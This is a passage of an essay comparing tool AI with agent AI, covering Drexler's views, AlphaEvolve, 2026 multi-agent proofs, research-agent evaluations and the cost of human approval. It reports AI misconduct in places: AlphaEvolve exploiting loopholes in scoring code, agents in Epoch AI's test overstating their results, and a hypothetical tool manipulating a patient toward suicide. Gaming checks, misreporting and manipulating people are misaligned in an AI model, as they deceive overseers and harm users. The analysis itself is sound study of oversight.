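A deep rejection of anthropomorphism is central to Drexler's thinking, according to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. It is the main subject of his November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, in which he argued that people expect intelligent machines to protect themselves because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution.

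Animals' mental abilities evolved because they helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce. AI developers instead keep the internal numbers that reduce errors on training tasks, and the network designs and datasets that lead to useful behaviour. None of this inherently rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. Self-driving cars, for example, can share what each one learns on the road, so the knowledge doesn't depend on any one car surviving. Drexler concludes that AI systems naturally develop "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task.

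Drexler compares this with breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for being useful and pleasant. The comparison suggests a different danger, that AI systems will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media already does, and that this will weaken people's judgement.

Drexler thinks AI systems could still acquire goals through imitation of human drives, reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with its surroundings, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure. LawZero's researchers also worry about language models imitating human drives. Drexler thinks these goals result from particular choices that developers can change, not from intelligence itself.

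In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version he states explicitly that AI systems can and do pursue goals, and that capable ones are not automatically safe. He adds the argument that anyone who thinks sufficiently capable AI must become a dangerous agent has to prove this for every possible design, whereas he needs only one design that avoids it.

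The evolutionary argument is a good reply to the idea that a survival instinct comes with intelligence. It is a weaker reply to Barnett and Gillen, who derive goals from the demands of research rather than ancestry. The point about the burden of proof is also right, but it concerns what could exist. A superintelligent tool is practically achievable only if developers can build Drexler's one design and that design is good at research.

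### AlphaEvolve

The best working example of research by bounded components is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that runs any candidate and scores it. The system then repeats a fixed loop:

1. Ordinary code picks an earlier program from a database, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
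2. A language model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, starting with quick tests so that bad candidates use little computing time.
4. The database keeps the promising programs, including some unusual ones that may lead somewhere later.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice, first to blocks of the matrix and then inside each block, handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs only 48, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The saving grows when a computer applies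 the method to blocks within blocks. Matrices about a million numbers wide have ten levels of blocks, so the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The evaluator checked how few multiplications the resulting methods needed. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known method for 13 other matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

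Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. In one version, the language model always started from the original program, so it could not build on earlier successes. In others, they left background information out of the prompt, stopped the system from improving its own instructions, let it change only a small part of the program, or used only a small language model. Each version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres. The first version matters most for tool AI because it shows that some of AlphaEvolve's ability comes from keeping and selecting programs, which ordinary code can do while the model keeps no memory between attempts.

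The loop depends on a sound evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, November 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve often matched the best known results and sometimes improved on them, but it was also very good at finding loopholes in the scoring code. For instance, if an evaluator allowed too much rounding error, AlphaEvolve might exploit the error instead of solving the problem.

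*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a January 2026 paper by Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, describes a successor that changes the division of labour. The system keeps training its language model on the scores of its own attempts while it works on a problem. One test was a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where the aim is to prove the lowest possible upper limit for a certain constant. The best human result was 0.380927, AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924, and the new system reached 0.380876. Its improvement on AlphaEvolve was 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the best human result. The developers achieved this by adding outcome-based training, although they can discard the trained model once it has solved the problem.

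### The AI co-scientist

Most sciences have no evaluator that runs in seconds, so Google's AI co-scientist hands its results to people. A scientist states a research goal, and separate components propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and refine the winners (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). All the components are language models with different instructions, so the ranking reflects only the models' own assessments until somebody runs an experiment.

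In one test, the co-scientist suggested compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. One of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, halving it in one cell line at a concentration of just 13 nanomolar. The system made this useful suggestion without taking any action in the laboratory. But many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients, so the experiment checked only an early step towards a treatment.

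### Would one integrated system do better?

Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* is that it is harder to ensure the safety of more powerful services, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

For any given task, Shah expects developers to build modular systems first, then replace them with integrated ones when they have enough data and computing power to train everything together. Branwen's case for agents gives another reason to expect this shift. People designed the method AlphaEvolve uses to pick programs from its database, and a system that learned to make this choice might waste fewer attempts.

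Drexler replies that an integrated agent has to do the same jobs internally, and only looks simpler because they are hidden. A Google translation system from 2017 is also good evidence that dividing work is efficient. One of its components learned to send fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and those networks came to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. But this division arose inside a single trained system, so it doesn't show that separate services, with boundaries that people can inspect, would be equally efficient.

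Developments since 2019 have supported Shah's view on this point. Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because abilities outside its task would use too many resources. Today a single language model can translate, write programs and plan a journey, and developers often create a new "service" by giving the same model different instructions. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but thought that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well.

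AlphaEvolve partly supports both sides. It uses a broad language model, as Shah would expect, but ordinary code limits that model to proposing changes to a program. The model knows far more than the task requires, so any safety has to come from how developers trained it and what the code lets it do, rather than from narrow knowledge.

### Can parts without goals form a whole that has one?

A collection of services could behave like an agent even if every service is harmless. AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps searching for algorithms that use fewer multiplications through a great many failures, though none of its parts has to pursue that goal from one attempt to the next. The system as a whole is goal-directed because it selects changes for the score they achieve.

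This is harmless because the goal is code that a person wrote, and it concerns only a calculation. If the evaluator instead read a company's bank balance, and the programs it tested could trade shares and send emails, the same loop, using the same language model, would pursue money in the outside world.

Drexler argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to a single agent with a utility function. Services can compete, a client can ask one to criticise another, and a fixed program can't renegotiate its task to suit a partner. So a collection need not act as one agent, though some will. Drexler accepts that there is no clear boundary between the two, that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident, and that systems built to maximise money pose especially difficult problems. He also compares a world of AI services to an economy, which gathers resources and improves technology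 without having a will, but an economy can also do a great deal of harm without one.

In the 2025 essay, Drexler proposes that some AI systems draw up alternative plans, others analyse them, and people choose among them. Further systems would then carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. The combined system would still pursue a goal, but people would choose that goal and could revise it at each round, as long as competition left them time to do so.

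### Who divides the problem?

Dividing research among services is difficult when decisions depend on one another, just as stored responses to obstacles multiply when each one depends on what came before. Ten services can settle ten decisions separately only if no decision changes the best choice for another. A good researcher works out which decisions are connected, but in an unsolved problem nobody may know this until much of the research is done. A laboratory that thinks an overactive enzyme causes a disease might set up services to design compounds that block it, test them for toxicity and plan trials. If the real cause is a faulty immune response, improving those services won't help, because the laboratory has divided up the wrong problem.

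Drexler would treat coordination as another set of services, which consult users, select and configure other services, and monitor the results. Ngo objected that a system able to combine services for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to plan over long periods. If the system had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Shah replied that a system can have broad understanding and still perform a bounded task, as in translation, and thought that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. Ngo and Shah agreed that the main question would be whether a coordinator divided in this way could compete with an integrated one.

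Nobody has shown that it could in open-ended research. The approach has worked best where people could divide the problem in advance and had a checker for the answers:

| Work | Can people divide it in advance? | What checks the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices with fewer steps | Yes | Exact arithmetic, almost at once |
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Yes | A simulator based on past workloads |
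| Finding compounds that might treat leukaemia | Partly | Tests on cells, then years of trials |
| Curing a disease of unknown cause | Not reliably | Mostly experiments and trials, over years |

A checker can sometimes make up for a poor division of the work, because the system can try many divisions and keep one that leads to a correct answer. This is most practical in mathematics, where a proof checker can test the result however the work was divided, as it did for the large teams of general agents that proved theorems in 2026. A laboratory can't try thousands of ways to divide a ten-year search for a cure, so it needs a good division near the start and a better one after each failure. If an AI service also supplies those divisions, it is doing the research-level planning that Drexler hoped to spread among many narrow services.

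## How agentic are the AI systems that now do research?

The AI systems behind the best research results of 2026 were agents, often working in large teams. Their autonomy varied considerably. In some projects people picked the problem and redirected the work, while in at least one people offered little more than encouragement. The implications of such a result for tool AI depend on who set the goal, who chose the steps, how long the system ran unattended, and whether it could act on anything outside a computer.

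### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

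1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set agents running on a new internal model to work on all the open ones, and on some easier problems.
2. They divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
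3. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, showing that a fluid with no viscosity can break down (the Euler equations describe such fluids).
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler proof.
5. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the others.
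6. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For 10,000 agents, that comes to an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. Nobody could have followed this as it happened, so the agents must have chosen nearly all the steps of the proof themselves. But people, like the director of a research institute, chose the problems, saw what the Euler result meant for the rest of the work, and decided where to concentrate their resources. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's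 mathematicians, which seems about right.

The agents had few means of acting. They could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, but they could not post on or log in to live websites. OpenAI also isolated and monitored them. But they had an enormous amount of computing power, and company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

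The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Scientific American reports that they had spent about a year on a method called forcing, which the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had devised. Mathematicians use it to try to make the equations break down through the outside force, a term that most experts had ignored. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's language models to work through the possibilities, and in August they proved that the Euler equations break down under a force. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI's effort drew on this work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was released, and that the two proofs differ significantly.

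On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The result is stronger than OpenAI's, and it came from two mathematicians working closely with a model. However, they had started much earlier, and by the time they released their proof they could read OpenAI's.

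### Riemann and Fermat

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but it did prove something new about the share of the zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches. The people involved did little more than tell it to keep going and "believe in itself". Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians afterwards worked out how the findings related to earlier work.

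People set the goal and Claude chose practically every step, but the result was a by-product of pursuing that goal. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to extend those approaches to the hypothesis itself.

On 20 November, Alpöge released the best-known AI result of the year, a proof of the full hypothesis found with Claude. This time a person played a larger part. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). It is unknown whether this guidance made the difference, because nobody ran the November system without it.

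The November proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

The work on Fermat's Last Theorem needed less planning because people already had a proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, but nobody had written the whole argument in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 11 days under one researcher. The agents had to fill in an enormous number of details, but they could follow the rough outline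 of the existing proof.

### The same model with and without a loop

None of these projects shows how much the agents' autonomy contributed. To find out, a laboratory would have to give the same model the same problem twice, once as an agent and once as a system that only answers. OpenAI doesn't report doing this for Navier–Stokes, and it had little reason to, because it is trying to build autonomous researchers. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The strongest research systems are agents partly because companies have spent their money on agents. A tool built on the same model and given millions of dollars of computing power might have failed, but nobody has published such an attempt.

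A few smaller cases come closer to a comparison. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used an internal version of it to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One result was a proof that there are non-sofic groups, which are infinite algebraic structures that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding all ten solutions cost only about $2,000 in tokens. Two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the result on non-sofic groups in ordinary chat windows, with no scaffold. Alpöge used Fable to reproduce about half of the ten results within 24 hours.

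A chat window is about as close as today's models come to working as a tool. Somebody types in a question and the model returns a proof, so at least one major open problem didn't need a team of agents. Both models did have an advantage over Astra, because the person asking knew that an answer was within reach. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus suspects that this matters a good deal. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, he wonders whether OpenAI's real advance was to find out which open problems suit this kind of search, and complains that the company didn't list the problems on which it failed. If he is right, choosing the question was a large part of the work, and a person can do that for a tool.

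Some tasks are impossible without acting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's results for Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

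The 30-point gap between Astra's scores comes from the code around the model. An earlier experiment on the public puzzles suggests how such a gap can arise. The official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

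Both setups run the model in a loop, so comparing them measures the value of good notes, not of autonomy. The result still matters for tool AI because scientists who consult a tool can also keep notes for it. A person could play ARC-AGI-3 by pressing whichever button the model selected. The score should be about the same, but the person would only slow the process down. Barnett and Gillen compared this arrangement to using a human as a puppet.

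### How AI companies use agents in their own research

AI companies also use agents for empirical research, mostly on AI itself. These agents run experiments on computers, and somebody has to interpret the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without further help, the tasks the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more, on technical questions and training environments, from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

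| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The agents did best on two tasks that mostly involve looking at something and reporting on it, which a tool could do. They did much worse when they had to build or change a complicated system.

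The fall from 46% to 35% is smaller than it would be if agents failed at a constant rate per hour. In that case, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 0.46² = 21%. Either the agents recover from some of their mistakes, or researchers hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. In the second case, the agents would look more persistent than they are.

People still make most of the large decisions. Help Net Security reports that high-level planning remained a rare part of agents' work in OpenAI's September figures. The pretraining researchers behind GPT-6 Astra credited all of its central ideas to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher's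 main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Codex is an agent, but in that case it acted as a tool would, by making a suggestion that a person could accept or reject.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a similar division of labour, based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. According to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still steer or contribute to the other 88%, and remain central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong. A month later, the head of Gemini development, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that agents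 now control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed how large that part is.

In June, Anthropic said that people made under 10% of the decisions about direction in its research, at least for incremental work between major changes of approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model with a fairly underspecified prompt*. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, where "led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Infobae adds that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share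 of work. The few decisions that people make may still determine the purpose of the rest.

### Tests that left agents alone

These companies measured agents on work that people had already broken into pieces. Two independent tests handed over a whole research question.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not been exposed to the human method, and each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

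*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes tests called shadow evaluations. Researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to the AI conference NeurIPS wrote down the main question of each. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each question and write a paper, which the same researchers reviewed. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

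The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of one budget unspent. Their own automated reviews included many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the experts, but the agents dropped them after testing them on poor or invented data.

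That last finding is encouraging for tool AI, because most of these failures are failures of agency, such as managing time badly or not knowing when to change direction. If the same models had only listed possible directions, the experts could have picked the good ones and tested them properly. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. One reader also pointed out that the results reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

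Finding a new idea may be the harder problem. The company Prime Intellect had agents research model training in a setting with quick feedback and no internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

### Why mathematics is a special case

In mathematics, the agents produced something that works like a tool's output. Once a proof is in Lean, its validity doesn't depend on whether 10,000 agents or one person found it, or on what they were trying to achieve. People only need to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, which takes expertise but far less work than checking the proof. But the process was still agentic, and a valid proof is no evidence that the agents behaved well during the 88 hours, so OpenAI also had to isolate and monitor them.

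When an idea takes little effort to check, a failed idea also wastes little. Claude's 650 unsuccessful ideas used only computing time. Testing them one after another in three-month laboratory experiments would have taken more than 160 years. A laboratory can run experiments side by side, but each one still needs equipment and staff, so a system for laboratory science has to be right far more often than one for mathematics.

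Even mathematics was much harder to automate without a formal checker. Google DeepMind's Aletheia has three components, all of them language models. One proposes a solution, another looks for errors, and a third revises the attempt until the second accepts it. Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of 30 Olympiad-level problems. In December 2025, DeepMind ran it on 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything else wrong* reports that of the 200 answers the researchers could clearly evaluate, 137 were wrong and only 13 were useful. Experts therefore had to read about 15 answers to find a useful one. Models have improved a lot since then, but mathematicians can also now avoid wrong answers altogether by asking for a Lean proof.

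How easily results can be checked doesn't explain every difference. Engineers can test whether code for serving models works and how fast it runs, yet OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of those tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, nonetheless expect quick progress on making AI systems faster and more efficient, because success there is easy to measure. They doubt this progress will carry over to open-ended research.

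Without a checker, somebody has to judge the work, and an agent's own account of it is unreliable. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated what they had found. At OpenAI, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Kirgis and colleagues could get reliable verdicts only because their reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and no such reviewers exist for a question that nobody has answered.

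Suppose 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on a disease with no treatment and produced a plan to cure it. A laboratory would have to decide whether to spend years testing the plan, with little evidence beyond the agents' reasoning and their record on other problems.

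## Could people use such a tool without turning it into an agent?

Suppose that a tool AI with no goals gives a laboratory a plan for curing a disease. The plan has 10,000 steps and depends on biology that nobody in the laboratory understands. People there can judge the tool by its record on other problems, test the cheapest steps first, or check a random sample of the steps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Bostrom's observation that people can verify a random selection of an oracle's answers when verifying them all would be too expensive. If 1% of the steps are wrong, checking 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if one particular step would cause a disaster, those 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including it, so passing them doesn't show that the plan is safe.

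For everything else, the laboratory depends on the tool's own explanation.

### Explaining a plan to the person who will use it

Karnofsky's short program ends by reporting the best action to the user. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky pointed out that four parts of it were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work:

1. understanding what the user wants
2. modelling the world well enough to predict what each action would cause
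3. choosing a good plan without examining every possible one
4. explaining the plan to the user

Language models have since made a lot of progress on the first. LawZero's Predictor is a proposal for the second and leaves the third largely to other components. The fourth can bring back the manipulation that a tool is supposed to avoid, even though it sounds like a matter of presentation.

Any readable explanation of a 10,000-step plan leaves out nearly all of it, so something has to decide what to include. If developers train the tool to decide, they need a way to score its explanations. Yudkowsky considered several possible scores and found a problem with each. One was the accuracy of the predictions that the tool explains to the user. A commenter called Viliam_Bur imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die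 soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable, because it has predicted that the report will drive the patient to despair and suicide. The patient's death then makes the forecast accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

Scoring the tool on the outcome of its answers instead of their accuracy doesn't help, because it might then say something false that leads the user to act in a way that scores well. If the score were the user's happiness, the tool could raise it by persuading the user to take drugs. With each of these scores, the tool chooses its words for their effect on a person, as an agent would. Developers could easily set up such a score by accident, because training a model on readers' ratings of its explanations rewards it for its effect on readers.

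A developer could instead score the explanation only on how faithfully it describes the tool's calculation. Manipulating people would then not raise the score, but a faithful description may be as useless to them as a chess engine's tree of billions of moves. The developer could restrict the tool to plans that people can follow, but this would exclude the plans that go furthest beyond human understanding.

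A fixed template is probably the best compromise. It could require the tool to always list the ten most harmful consequences it predicts, the chance of each, and the two best alternatives. No part of the tool would then choose facts for their effect on the reader. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher whom Branwen cites, warned that a summary might omit a drawback that matters to people or present a suggestion in the most attractive way possible. A template deals with the attractive presentation but only partly with the omissions, because the people who write it have to know which kinds of harm to ask about.

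Explanations matter much less when a checker can verify the answer. The proof checker Lean, for example, rejects an invalid proof however persuasive the explanation is. No checker can verify a plan to cure a disease, but people can test some of its steps, such as by making a proposed protein and measuring its shape. A careful laboratory would therefore ask for the plan in stages that each end in a measurement, and review each stage before going on to the next.

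### What approval costs

Reviewing every piece takes time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how little anyone gains by speeding up one part of a job while the rest stays slow. If a fraction *p* of the job becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

times faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to people who oversee AI systems. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast.

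Suppose a research tool takes 1 hour to produce a plan and people take 10 hours to review it. If engineers make the tool 100 times faster, the total falls from 11 hours to 10.01, a saving of only 9%. Skipping the review would make the original process 11 times faster and the improved one about 1,000 times faster, so the temptation to skip it grows as the tool gets faster.

A plan that people approve in advance also covers only the conditions they had in mind. If a compound turns out to poison the liver, the tool has to draw up a new plan and people have to review it. Twenty such surprises would take the faster tool 12 minutes and the reviewers 200 hours. People could save time by approving some responses beforehand, such as moving to the next compound on a list, but only for obstacles they expect. If they let the system decide how to respond to unexpected obstacles and carry on, it becomes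 an agent.

These figures leave out the experiments. If each plan leads to a three-month laboratory trial, 10 hours of review add only about half a percent to the total time. Approval therefore adds little delay in much of medicine, but a lot in trading, programming and AI research, where the rest of the work runs at computer speed. The small delay in medicine is fortunate for tool AI, because medical plans are among the hardest to check automatically.

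People may not review carefully even when they have the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. Most of those requests are harmless, so a high rate is expected. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real programmer would.

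Users did much better with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. A tool AI would mostly present plans, so these figures are less discouraging than the experiment's results. They support giving people a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

Anthropic drew a different lesson from the figures. In August 2026, it replaced user approval of each action with an automated check as the default on several subscription plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

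Many users had already turned a tool into an agent by letting it act without their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble, which may be a sensible way to supervise an agent.

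### From "report" to "execute"

Converting a tool into an agent takes very little code:

```
repeat until the goal is met:
    action = tool(goal, data)
    execute(action)          # a tool would have: report(action)
    data = data + what happened
```

A programmer can turn the tool into an agent without changing anything inside it, by replacing "report" with "execute", adding the result to the data and repeating. Even LawZero plans to build such a loop around its Predictor.

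Most of the difficulty is in executing the actions. If the actions are commands on a computer, software that carries them out already exists. If they are laboratory experiments, somebody has to provide robots, chemicals and money, and perhaps get permission from a regulator. The owner of a tool can refuse to connect it to any of these. But a customer who can send the tool questions and read its answers can write the loop and connect it to their own machines. The owner might notice thousands of automated questions and cut the customer off, but that won't work if the owner has published the model or somebody has stolen it.

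### Why people might prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that people will choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Branwen argues that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. A driver wants to arrive without driving, and an investor wants money rather than a tip about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. Anyone who keeps a slower system then loses out to competitors. Branwen also argues that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them, until they correct fewer mistakes than they cause. He concedes that regulation or fear of disasters could slow or even stop the change, "but the pressure will always be there".

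Karnofsky had expected the opposite, partly because all the software he could think of seemed to make suggestions. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky answered that people mainly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers move data in memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Factory robots move the parts themselves, and trading programs place their own orders. Programmers ask for human input mostly where a machine can't yet do something. Yudkowsky's example was theorem-proving software that relied on a person to suggest the route to a proof.

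Yudkowsky's examples refute the claim about software in general, but they are weaker evidence about research. A car constantly adjusts its fuel mixture within limits that engineers have tested, and a bad adjustment does little harm. People still insist on approving rare and expensive decisions, even when a computer has done most of the analysis. Choosing which drug to test on patients is such a decision, while running the next simulation is much more like adjusting the fuel mixture.

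### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". This looked like a good forecast for a couple of years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Chatbots answered questions on almost every subject and mostly left their users to act on the answers. Karnofsky was also right that developers would be able to separate the last step, carrying out an action, from the rest, since the same model can now answer in a chat window or run as an agent. But he didn't see why a careful owner would write the loop that makes a model an agent, and by 2026 the leading AI companies were all selling agents.

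Use of agents has grown quickly. OpenAI released its agent Codex in April 2025, at first only for programmers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that almost none of the people using OpenAI's products at outside organisations used Codex in August 2025, but about 17% did by June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex's weekly users at more than 5 million at the start of June. The total had passed 20 million by late August, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), though some of that last increase may come from counting the newer ChatGPT Work together with Codex.

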